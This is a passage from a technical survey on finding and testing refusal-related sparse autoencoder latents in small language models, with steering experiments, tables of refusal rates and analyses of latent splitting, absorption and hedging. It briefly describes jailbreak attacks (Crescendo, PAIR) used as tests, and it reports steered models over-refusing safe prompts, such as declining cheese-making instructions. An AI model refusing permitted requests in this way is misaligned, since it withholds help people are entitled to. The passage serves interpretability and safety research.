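Latent 2191 is the only one in the top eight of all three lists. Its decoder vector corresponds to the word "as", the usual opening of these refusals. Its cosine with the probe direction is 0.16, or 0.25 when the direction comes only from questions about recent events, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. This is a weak match by the standards of the Qwen 1.5 study, but adding its decoder vector was enough to make the model open its answer like a refusal.

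Activation difference favoured another latent, number 4314, which marks a type of hedge. It fires on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers, a gap of 70 percentage points. Latent 2191 fires on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, a gap of 51 points. Some of the disagreement between the lists may come from the encoder ranking, because scaling a direction up does not fix the bias problem. The study does not report testing its SAE on a vector of zeros, which would show whether the SAE has that problem.

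The choice of direction matters here too. In the same model and layer, the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers had a cosine of only 0.46 with the probe direction. The difference in means also contained words about the present, such as "current" and "currently", presumably because the refused questions were about recent events. The decomposition identity applies to the difference in means and not to the probe direction, so a latent's low cosine with the probe direction is weak evidence of how much it contributes to the difference in means.

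The SAE's error term was also large. The SAE was trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and explained only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations. Errors that are similar for refusals and wrong answers cancel in the subtraction, so the SAE may reconstruct the difference in means better than it reconstructs individual activations. One can check this for any particular SAE by computing the difference between the mean errors and its dot product with $\hat r$.

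## Testing what a selected latent does

To test whether a model uses a given latent when it produces its reply, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs and compare the replies. This test is needed because activation sums and decompositions of the refusal direction describe only how the model's activations differ between two sets of prompts.

### Why a latent can mark refusals without causing them

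Rankings by activation depend only on when and how strongly each latent fires. A latent's effect on the reply also depends on its decoder vector and on how later layers respond to that vector.

Suppose that later layers push the model towards refusal in proportion to the activation's dot product with $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Latent P has decoder vector $(0, 0, 1)$ and fires at 5 on every harmful prompt and on no harmless one. Latent Q has decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and fires at 2 on only half of the harmful prompts. P separates the two sets perfectly but adds $5 \times 0 = 0$ to the push towards refusal. Q is less reliable at identifying harmful prompts, but it adds $2 \times 1 = 2$ whenever it fires. P might represent the topic of the request or a decision that other latents cause.

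Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an effect on the model's output that a person can understand. They score latents on both properties and find that latents rarely score high on both. Contrast datasets select for input features, so a ranking based on these datasets will probably include many latents like P.

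If a latent's decoder vector points along the refusal direction, adding it will produce refusals even if the latent never fires on real prompts. Steering can therefore show that a latent is enough to cause refusal, but testing whether the model relies on it requires ablation.

### Dose, controls and coherence

Some researchers add a multiple of the decoder vector to the activations. Others clamp the latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $c$. If they add the reconstruction error back, clamping changes an activation $x$ to

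$$x' = x + (c - z_j)\,d_j.$$

With $c = 12$, clamping adds $12\,d_j$ at a token where the latent is inactive, but only $3\,d_j$ where its activation is already 9. Clamping a latent that activates on harmful requests therefore changes harmless prompts the most.

The effect of a push depends on the ratio of its length to the activation's length, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. Let $\rho$ be that ratio. If the push is perpendicular to the activation, the new activation has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ with the old one. That is 0.96 for $\rho = 0.3$, 0.74 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.49 for $\rho = 1.8$. At high doses, the activation loses most of what it represented before.

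*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives an example of a misleading steering result. In Llama 3.2 3B, a push along a probe's refusal direction raised the share of replies that a judging model counted as refusals from 0% to 75%, but an equal push in the opposite direction raised it to 83%. An effect that appears with either sign cannot come from what the direction represents. Both pushes were about eight times as long as the activation. The test had only 12 questions, but Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly. A push of six times the activation's length produced 87% refusals. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the length produced 30% and 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions of equal size. The direction had an effect of its own in Gemma, but a much smaller one than the 87% figure suggests.

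The refusal test in the Qwen3-Instruct SAE release, by He and colleagues, used a random latent as a control. To select the refusal latent, they

1. computed a refusal direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues and took the layer where it worked best;
2. ran the model on a request for help with hacking, followed by a one-sentence refusal that they had written;
3. kept the latents that were active on at least five tokens of that refusal;
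4. tried each of these and kept the most effective one.

The researchers then added the selected latent's decoder vector to every token except the first and measured refusals on XSTest, WildGuard (a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, some of them disguised) and Arditi and colleagues' prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Safe prompts refused: unsteered | Steered | Unsafe prompts refused: unsteered | Steered |
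|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Arditi and colleagues | 0.9% | 10.6% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 4.4% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arditi and colleagues | 0.8% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

On XSTest, the latent made Qwen3-4B more inclined to refuse in general, raising refusals by 26.5 percentage points on unsafe prompts and by 48.4 on safe ones. The results on unsafe prompts alone would have looked like better recognition of harm.

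When He and colleagues steered with the random latent instead, refusals almost disappeared, even on unsafe prompts. They reasonably conclude that the choice of latent is critical. But a good control should leave the model's behaviour roughly unchanged, and this result suggests that the dose was disruptive whichever latent they used. Their dose curves also suggest this, because refusals of unsafe prompts rose with the dose of the selected latent, peaked and then collapsed.

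The scoring adds to the uncertainty. He and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains one of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Garbled text contains none of these phrases, so it counts as compliance.

A coherence check addresses this problem. Morise steered Llama-3.1-8B towards seven kinds of discussion question and had a second model judge whether each output was of the intended kind and rate how fluent and well-formed it was from 0 to 5. As the dose increased, more outputs were of the intended kind, but fluency eventually fell, so Morise compares methods only at doses where the fluency score is at least 4.5. A study of refusal could use the same rule if it measures fluency only on requests the steered model still answers, because a stock refusal is fluent whatever the request was.

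### Amplifying one latent in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported the most detailed test of a single refusal latent in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked whether amplifying such a latent could make a model safer without retraining it. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, where the training loss was far lower than at the other layers they tried. About 86% of the training examples were web text and the rest were mostly conversations, all formatted in the model's chat template.

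To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and listed the 52 latents that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each one to 12 in turn and measured refusals on 250 random WildGuard prompts. Latent 22373 produced the largest increase in refusals of unsafe prompts, from 57.5% to 97%. Latent 20528 produced the second-largest, to 84%.

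Of the 52 latents in that search, 39 did not raise refusals of unsafe prompts, although every one had been active during a refusal. Another four raised the refusal rate to 58%, half a point above the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless list two of those four, 7866 and 13829, among the latents that mediate refusal. The 39 ineffective latents also serve as an unplanned control. The SAE's decoder vectors all have the same length, so each latent received a push of similar size, and the size of the push alone cannot explain the effect of latent 22373.

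The main tests used clamp values of 10 and 12. In the table below, Crescendo is a test in which an attacking model leads the target step by step through a conversation towards a harmful request. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the model to behave responsibly.

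| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
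| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The gain in safety was real. The 250 prompts used to choose the latent came from the same WildGuard test set as the final evaluation, which could inflate the improvement in the first row, but the Crescendo attacks were independent of that choice and also succeeded less often. The result is less impressive compared with a system prompt, which stopped slightly more of the Crescendo attacks and barely affected the benchmarks.

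The latent also caused a lot of over-refusal. At a clamp value of 12, refusals on WildGuard rose by 38 percentage points for unsafe prompts and by 62 for safe ones. Unsafe prompts had less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the odds of a refusal also grew more on safe prompts (about 34-fold) than on unsafe ones (about 17-fold). So the latent made refusal more likely without making it more selective. Clamping may be partly responsible, because it raises the latent's activation most where the latent would otherwise be inactive.

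The benchmark losses are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting the questions wrong. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model chose answer C far more often than the others. Passing activations through the SAE without steering left MMLU accuracy at 66.5% and GSM8K accuracy at 85.7%, so the SAE's imperfect reconstruction wasn't the cause either.

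To see whether the damage was specific to refusal, they amplified latent 216, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy whatever the question. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark losses were sometimes larger than with the refusal latent, which suggests that forcing any single latent to a high value can harm unrelated abilities. This is only one comparison, though, and a value of 12 may not be equally extreme for both latents.

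Latent 216 also shows that a rise in refusals of safe prompts is not enough to identify a refusal latent. It was one of the 52 latents active in the Molotov refusal, and in the search it raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 30%. The judging model may have counted some of the philosophical digressions as refusals.

The effect depended strongly on steering strength. O'Brien and colleagues tested latent 22373 against PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The attack succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 82% with the latent clamped to 6. Clamping it to 10 lowered the success rate to 41%, and clamping it to 12 lowered it to 10%. In a separate test, they multiplied the latent's natural value instead of clamping it. A factor of 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and did not change benchmark scores, but MMLU accuracy dropped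 sharply once the factor exceeded 500. The latent must therefore have had a small nonzero value on ordinary exam questions too.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure found a latent with a more favourable range. Clamping latent 28305 to 1.5 raised refusals on WildGuard from 59.8% to 72.8% for unsafe prompts and from 3.1% to 6.9% for safe ones. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.4 points, while GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. With the latent clamped to 3, GSM8K accuracy was 7%. Another Llama latent, 22992, shows why refusal rates need a coherence check. Clamping it to 4 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 88%, but the model answered fewer than 1 in 500 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly, far below what random guessing would score.

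For practical use, O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as unsafe. In their trial, this kept 28 of the 38 points gained on unsafe WildGuard prompts and avoided much of the damage elsewhere. The classifier, rather than the latent, then identifies which requests are harmful.

### Tracing refusal back to earlier layers

Latents active during a refusal may come too late in the process to explain why the model refused. *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* looks for earlier ones in Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It takes the refusal direction $\hat r$ at layer 15 and the last template token, and measures its strength as $m = \hat r \cdot x^{(15)}_{\text{last}}$. As described earlier, it ranks latents by the dot product of the decoder vector with the gradient of $m$, summed over all prompt tokens. The same sum, with $g_t$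 as the gradient at layer 5 on token $t$, predicts how much $m$ changes when a researcher adds $\alpha d_j$ to every prompt token:

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha \sum_t d_j \cdot g_t.$$

For example, if the dot products on three tokens are 0.05, 0.02 and $-0.01$, then adding the latent with $\alpha = 30$ should raise $m$ by about 1.8. This is a linear approximation of a nonlinear model, so the researchers also checked the top latents by steering with them.

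The researchers wrote three harmless requests that they expected to be close to the border of refusal. The model answered all three. They then added one latent at a time to the prompt tokens, usually at the highest activation that Neuronpedia records for it. They did not add it to the reply tokens, so that it would affect the reply only through how the model represented the request.

| Request | Latent added | Content of the refusal |
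|---|---|---|
| a strategy for hugging a person | sexual content | declines to produce sexually explicit material |
| a strategy for hugging a person | domination | describes hugging without consent as assault |
| a lab experiment on a new bacterium | infectious disease | warns of a potentially dangerous pathogen |
| getting a client to pay for a service | scam | refuses to explain how to scam people |
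| getting a client to pay for a service | hiding | refuses advice on concealing money |

The refusal direction also produced refusals, but the model gave more general reasons. For the hug, the model mentioned mutual consent and cultural differences. The contrast was weaker for the bacterium, where the refusal direction alone led the model to cite much the same dangers as the infectious-disease latent did.

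The latents with the most negative scores for the hugging request had friendlier labels, such as social gestures, farewells and greetings. Randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on $m$ than the top ones. Latent 2213, which scored high for the bacterium request, had a vague label about complex causes and effects. A reader who looked through its texts thought it marks the ends of phrases about a process that leads to something terrible, which would fit its effect on refusal.

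The same reader objected to using the wording of the refusals as evidence. A model may already be set to refuse before it generates a justification. Models steered into refusing have given absurd reasons for not explaining how to make a teddy bear, much as Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues. On this view, a refusal that mentions scams is at best circumstantial evidence that a representation of scams led to it.

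This objection doesn't apply to the gradient evidence. The researchers compute $m$ at the last template token, before the model has written anything, so a justification written later can't affect $m$. Together, the gradients and the steering show that these latents' directions can strengthen the refusal direction in Gemma.

These tests don't show that such latents produce the model's ordinary refusals. The refusal study's score measures what would happen if a latent became more active. It leaves out the latent's actual activation, so it can be high for a latent that is inactive on the prompt. Earlier work by Batson and colleagues on athletes and their sports multiplied the gradient by the activation to estimate how much the latent contributes on that prompt. The refusal study also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and tested only the three handwritten requests.

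The wording of a refusal could match the latent even if the latent played no special part in the decision to refuse. The model can attend to the altered prompt tokens while it writes its explanation, so a scam latent could make the explanation mention scams even when something else caused the refusal. One could test this by adding the refusal direction together with a topical latent that has a low gradient score. If the reply still cited that topic, its wording would be weak evidence of what caused the refusal.

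### A latent active on 97% of refusals

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* studies refusals to answer harmless questions about events after Qwen3-1.7B's training data ends, rather than safety refusals. It does not test whether these refusals use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. Its results are relevant here because they show how poorly activity can predict effect.

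Latent 14034 fires on 97% of the refusals, and its decoder vector corresponds to words such as "Sorry" and "Oops". The study added this vector at two strengths to the last prompt token's activation after the final layer, using 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. None of the 60 replies began with an apology. The model's normal refusals don't contain apologies either, so the latent marks an apologetic tone that never appears in the text.

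The latent had some effect. At the higher dose, 13 of 30 replies began with "There". Eight of the 60 replies (13%) counted as refusals, and all eight began that way, but this refusal rate is no higher than the highest rate among the random directions.

Latent 2191, which is associated with the word "as", had a much stronger effect. Its decoder vector made no difference at 0.12 times the typical length of an activation, so a test at that strength alone would have missed the effect. At 0.24 times that length, the most likely first word became a typical refusal opening for 11 of 30 questions, and at 0.46 times it did so for all 30.

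Even so, only 27% to 30% of the replies became full refusals. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When the study forced the model to begin with "As" without changing its activations, 37% of the replies became refusals, compared with 27% for "No". Steering with latent 2191 thus seems to do little more than choose the first word. This may be partly because the test took place after the final layer, where a latent can affect only the choice of words, since no further layers can turn a representation of the request into a decision. A latent that does nothing there might still have an effect at an earlier layer.

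### Choosing latents by their effect

These results suggest selecting latents by how they affect the model's output rather than by which inputs activate them. Arad and colleagues report that, for steering towards concepts in general, leaving out latents with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better and competitive with supervised methods.

That finding bears on a dispute about whether SAEs are useful for steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards given concepts, found that simple baselines outperform SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and name the latents, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. Poor selection therefore explains much of the original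 gap, but an SAE that needs labelled examples loses one of its advantages over simpler methods.

The two groups differ somewhat on how much interpretation can help in choosing latents. Arad and colleagues found that latents that clearly respond to a concept seldom clearly affect the output. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, used alone, still selected latents that were surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. The benchmark covers many kinds of concept, so neither result establishes how refusal latents behave.

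*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how they change the model's confidence in its next token, and this steered better than selecting by output score in all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting only the latents with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose decoder vectors resemble a probe's direction tended to be about equally effective, including some that the statistical ranking had missed. This is one reason to intervene on several latents together.

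Testing every latent by its effect on full replies would take a lot of compute. For the Phi-3 SAE, testing all 24,576 latents on 250 prompts would require about 6.1 million replies, whereas testing the 52 candidates required 13,000. Shortlisting latents by activation is therefore a sensible first step, as long as the final choice depends on an intervention. The researcher should then test the selected latent on held-out prompts, as with the top result of any ranking.

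## How a single latent can miss or blur a concept

A latent that passes an intervention test may still cover only part of a concept, or mix it with another. SAE training rewards a close reconstruction from few active latents, but it doesn't ensure that each concept gets its own latent. Researchers have measured the resulting faults mostly on simple concepts, such as a word's first letter, where they know the right answer for every token. The worked examples below about harmful requests are invented.

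### Splitting and composition

An SAE splits a concept when it uses several narrower latents for it instead of one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains the cause with punctuation marks. An SAE with one latent for punctuation and another for commas needs two active latents on every comma. If it has enough latents to give each mark its own, it can drop the general one and add the general direction to each specific decoder vector. Each mark then needs only one active latent, which the sparsity objective rewards.

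When an SAE splits harmful requests by topic, the ranking rules can miss the latents that detect them. Suppose an SAE has no general latent for harmful requests, only ten latents for ten topics, and the harmful prompts cover the topics equally. Each latent fires on 10% of the harmful prompts and on no harmless ones, so its separation score is only 0.10, even though the ten together identify every harmful prompt. Ranking latents by their lowest score across topics, as Ferrando and colleagues do across entity types, filters out topic-specific latents, so all ten score 0.

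Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detect when a concept is split across latents by training a classifier on the best latent for the concept, then on the best two, and so on. They measure each classifier by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed cases. They count a split when adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the second latent raised F1 a lot for words that start with L, because one latent fired on the lowercase letter and the other on the capital. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

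Large SAEs can also merge independent concepts into a single latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so only one fires on a blue square. To look for such combinations in real SAEs, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent for harmful requests within role-play would be a similar combination, and a researcher who tested it only on plain harmful requests might never see it fire.

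### Absorption

In absorption, the SAE still has a general latent, but that latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for harm and the second for weapons. Latent H represents harmful requests and has decoder vector $(1, 0)$, while latent W represents requests for weapon instructions. The SAE can reconstruct both kinds of request perfectly in two ways.

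| Request | Activation | H and W if W's decoder vector is (0, 1) | H and W if W's decoder vector is (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful, other topic | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| harmful, weapons | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

In the last column, a weapons request activates one latent instead of two, and the activations add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower, even though latent H no longer activates on any weapons request.

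If 30 of 100 harmful prompts are about weapons, latent H fires on the other 70 and still looks like a good harmfulness latent. On a test set of only weapons prompts, it never fires. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't recognise these requests as harmful, although the first number of the activation is 1 for them, as for every other harmful request. Steering with latent H would not reveal the problem, because its decoder vector is still exactly the harm direction.

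Absorption happens when a specific concept occurs only together with a more general one. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent. If the general concept is harmfulness, the topic of weapons would not meet this condition, because plenty of harmless text is about weapons, but requests for weapon instructions come much closer.

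Their main example from a real SAE is latent 6510 in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. It seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell much more than when they set any other latent to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

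A cosine of 0.12 would look unimpressive in a comparison with a refusal direction, yet here the latent accounted for the model's answer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because attention has by then moved the information to later tokens.

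### Mixed meanings

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents, a latent for one concept can also pick up part of another that has no latent of its own, if the two concepts tend to occur together. They call this hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss.

In one example, an autoencoder has a single latent for two features, and the second feature occurs only with the first. Suppose 30% of texts are harmful requests unrelated to weapons, with activation $(1, 0)$, 10% are harmful requests about weapons, with activation $(1, 1)$, and the rest are not harmful requests. A latent along $(1, 0)$ reconstructs the first group perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is about $(0.96, 0.29)$, which lowers the average to 0.07 by doing much better on the weapons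 requests and slightly worse on the others. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because a latent along this mixed direction fires on the same texts as one along $(1, 0)$.

The mixed latent has an activation of 0.96 on ordinary harmful requests and 1.25 on weapons requests. The harm component is the same in both, so the difference comes from the weapons component and does not show that the model represents weapons requests as more harmful. A harmless text about weapons, with activation $(0, 1)$, would give 0.29.

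If two concepts rarely occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. For example, if cooking rarely appears in harmful requests, a request about poisoning a meal might activate the harmfulness latent less than it should.

In these small examples, an SAE with enough latents separates concepts that are merely correlated. Real SAEs almost certainly have too few, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso expect hedging to be the norm. To measure it, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, continued training, and compared how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones with how far they moved along random directions. Pure latents should not have moved along the new ones. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained with 65,536, the most they tried.

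In one trial, a single latent was added to an SAE, and it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed the most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Before the addition, that latent had represented both the attribute and the links. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse.

### Concepts and signals that no latent represents

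Some concepts never get a latent. Leask and colleagues showed this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, mainly for GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, whereas a worse reconstruction meant that the smaller SAE already represented the same thing. Both kinds of latent were common. According to Bussmann and colleagues, when an SAE doubles in size, about a third of the latents are new and the rest cover old concepts more sparsely.

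An SAE is most likely to lack latents for concepts that are rare in its training data. Kissane and colleagues, for example, found no good latent for refusal in their SAE trained on web text. It is unclear how rare a concept must be before an SAE has no latent for it, so failing to find a refusal latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent refusal.

Even when a concept has its own latent, an SAE can miss it if the latent's activation falls below a threshold. The BatchTopK SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained keep the strongest activations across a whole batch of training tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this rule, and activations below it are set to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent whose raw value is 0.4 on each of 12 tokens has an activation sum of 0, while a latent that reaches 0.6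 on one token has a sum of 0.6. A mildly worded harmful request could produce the first pattern. A researcher can check the encoder's raw values before concluding that a prompt has no effect on a latent.

The reconstruction error can also matter for behaviour, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured how much in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers two models, has one set of latents for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model.

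Researchers fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. They then replaced one part of the base activations, either the latents' reconstruction or the error term (what the reconstruction misses), with the same part from the chat model. Over whole replies, replacing the reconstruction closed 59% of the gap, and replacing the error term closed slightly more. So for whole replies, the error term contained at least as much of what makes the chat model different as the latents did.

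The result was different at the start of the reply, where replacing the reconstruction closed 78% of the gap and replacing the error did far worse. This is encouraging for studying refusal, because a refusal usually shows in the first few words. However, the measurement covers only the second to tenth tokens, and many refusals begin at the first.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The texts that activate a latent most strongly don't show where it should fire but doesn't. Chanin and colleagues point out that most work on SAEs relies on these examples, and that more careful studies often check only whether a latent's activations fit its label. For latent 6510, such a check finds many words that start with S but doesn't reveal that the latent fails to fire on "short".

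In the invented absorption example, the texts that activate latent H most strongly would all be harmful requests, so its label would be "harmful requests", which is too broad. In the hedging example, the label would be too narrow. Weapons requests give the mixed latent its highest activation, 1.25, so they would fill the list of strongest texts and the label would be "weapons requests", although three quarters of the texts that activate the latent are about something else.

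Minder and colleagues used a better procedure to interpret their crosscoder latents. They read texts from five ranges of activation strength, guessed what the latent represents, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. They also scored automatic labels more strictly. A language model had to distinguish texts that activate the latent from similar texts that don't, which is harder than distinguishing them from random text.

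### Refusal-related latents in Gemma 2 2B

The same crosscoder shows how narrow refusal-related latents can be. Minder and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of both models, using web text and chat data. Of its 73,728 latents, 134 had almost no decoder vector for the base model, which marks them as specific to the chat model. Four of these fire on different kinds of requests the model might refuse, and a fifth fires after a refusal. The researchers tested the four on the same prompts: how to build a bomb, why men are so evil, whether sex should hurt, and a statement of dislike for French people.

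| Latent | What it fires on | Highest activation on each of the four prompts, in descending order |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 75.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 24613 | harmful content in the user's message | 77.2, 20.1, 14.5, 0 |
| 20384 | unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes | 53.5, 47.9, 0, 0 |
| 7736 | sensitive content in general | 64.9, 55.5, 43.6, 42.2 |
| 38009 | a refusal that the model has already given | not tested on these prompts |

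Latent 20384 had an activation of 47.9 on the remark about French people and 0 on the bomb question. Anyone who took it for the model's refusal latent would conclude that asking how to build a bomb does not trigger refusal in the model. The paper's summary describes this latent as being about requests for harmful instructions, which contradicts its activation of 0 on the bomb question. This is probably an editing slip, but it shows that a wrong label can easily survive when nobody checks it against a prompt. Latent 7736 would do best under a rule that rewards latents for covering many topics, but it is so broad that it also fires on a medical question about sex.

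Latent 38009 reached an activation of 44.8 after the model declined to insult Swiss people, and 29.1 on a made-up exchange in which the user asked where Paris is and the assistant apologized for not being able to answer. So it seems to mark the refusal itself, whatever the request was. Template tokens account for 96.6% of its activity, compared with 27% for latent 70149.

To test for an effect, the researchers steered the chat model with two of these latents while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With latent 70149 at its highest recorded activation, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. Latent 20384 had to be raised to five times its highest activation before the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then discussed how cheese is made, so neither latent produced a lasting refusal.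 The test used only one prompt, and the wording of a steered refusal is weak evidence of what caused it.

The count of 134 latents also depends on the training method. An earlier version of the crosscoder, which penalized the sum of activations, had 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat model. About two thirds of them were also present in the base model, so a decoder vector of zero, like an activation of zero, does not prove that a concept is absent. In some cases the penalty had shrunk a small base-model decoder vector to zero, and in others different latents represented the same concept on the base side. Only one of the 134 latents found with BatchTopK was a false case of this kind.

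### Dependence on size and random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same layer often find different latents, which suggests that latents are not the model's own units. The differences arise partly from SAE size. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fired on female words, including the names Lily and Sue, in an SAE with 300 latents. The matching latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents missed both names, because each name now had its own latent. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

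An SAE's latents also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward network (MLP) in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE decomposes the activations in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

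That 30% is an average, and a refusal latent may well be more reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most fired rarely, on surface forms of words. A latent with a strong effect on refusal is therefore more likely to be stable than a random latent, although the study does not examine refusal specifically.

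Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Suppose a concept occupies a plane. One SAE might learn latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. No latent in the first SAE has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the second, yet both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model, where SAEs recovered the subspace but divided it up differently with each seed. If refusal spans several dimensions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, two researchers with different SAEs could find different refusal latents for the same reason.

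### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-studied attempt to reduce these faults is the Matryoshka SAE from Bussmann and colleagues. In their main version, with 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. A general latent in the first group has to keep firing on cases that a later latent also covers, because otherwise the first group would reconstruct those cases badly.

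They compared it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on words' first letters in Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The small loss in reconstruction looks worth accepting for someone who wants a general harmfulness latent, though training also took about 50% longer. But the first group of latents is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but mix more meanings within latents. In their experiments, giving each inner group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE. They do not expect any such weighting to remove both faults, because the right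 balance can differ between latents.

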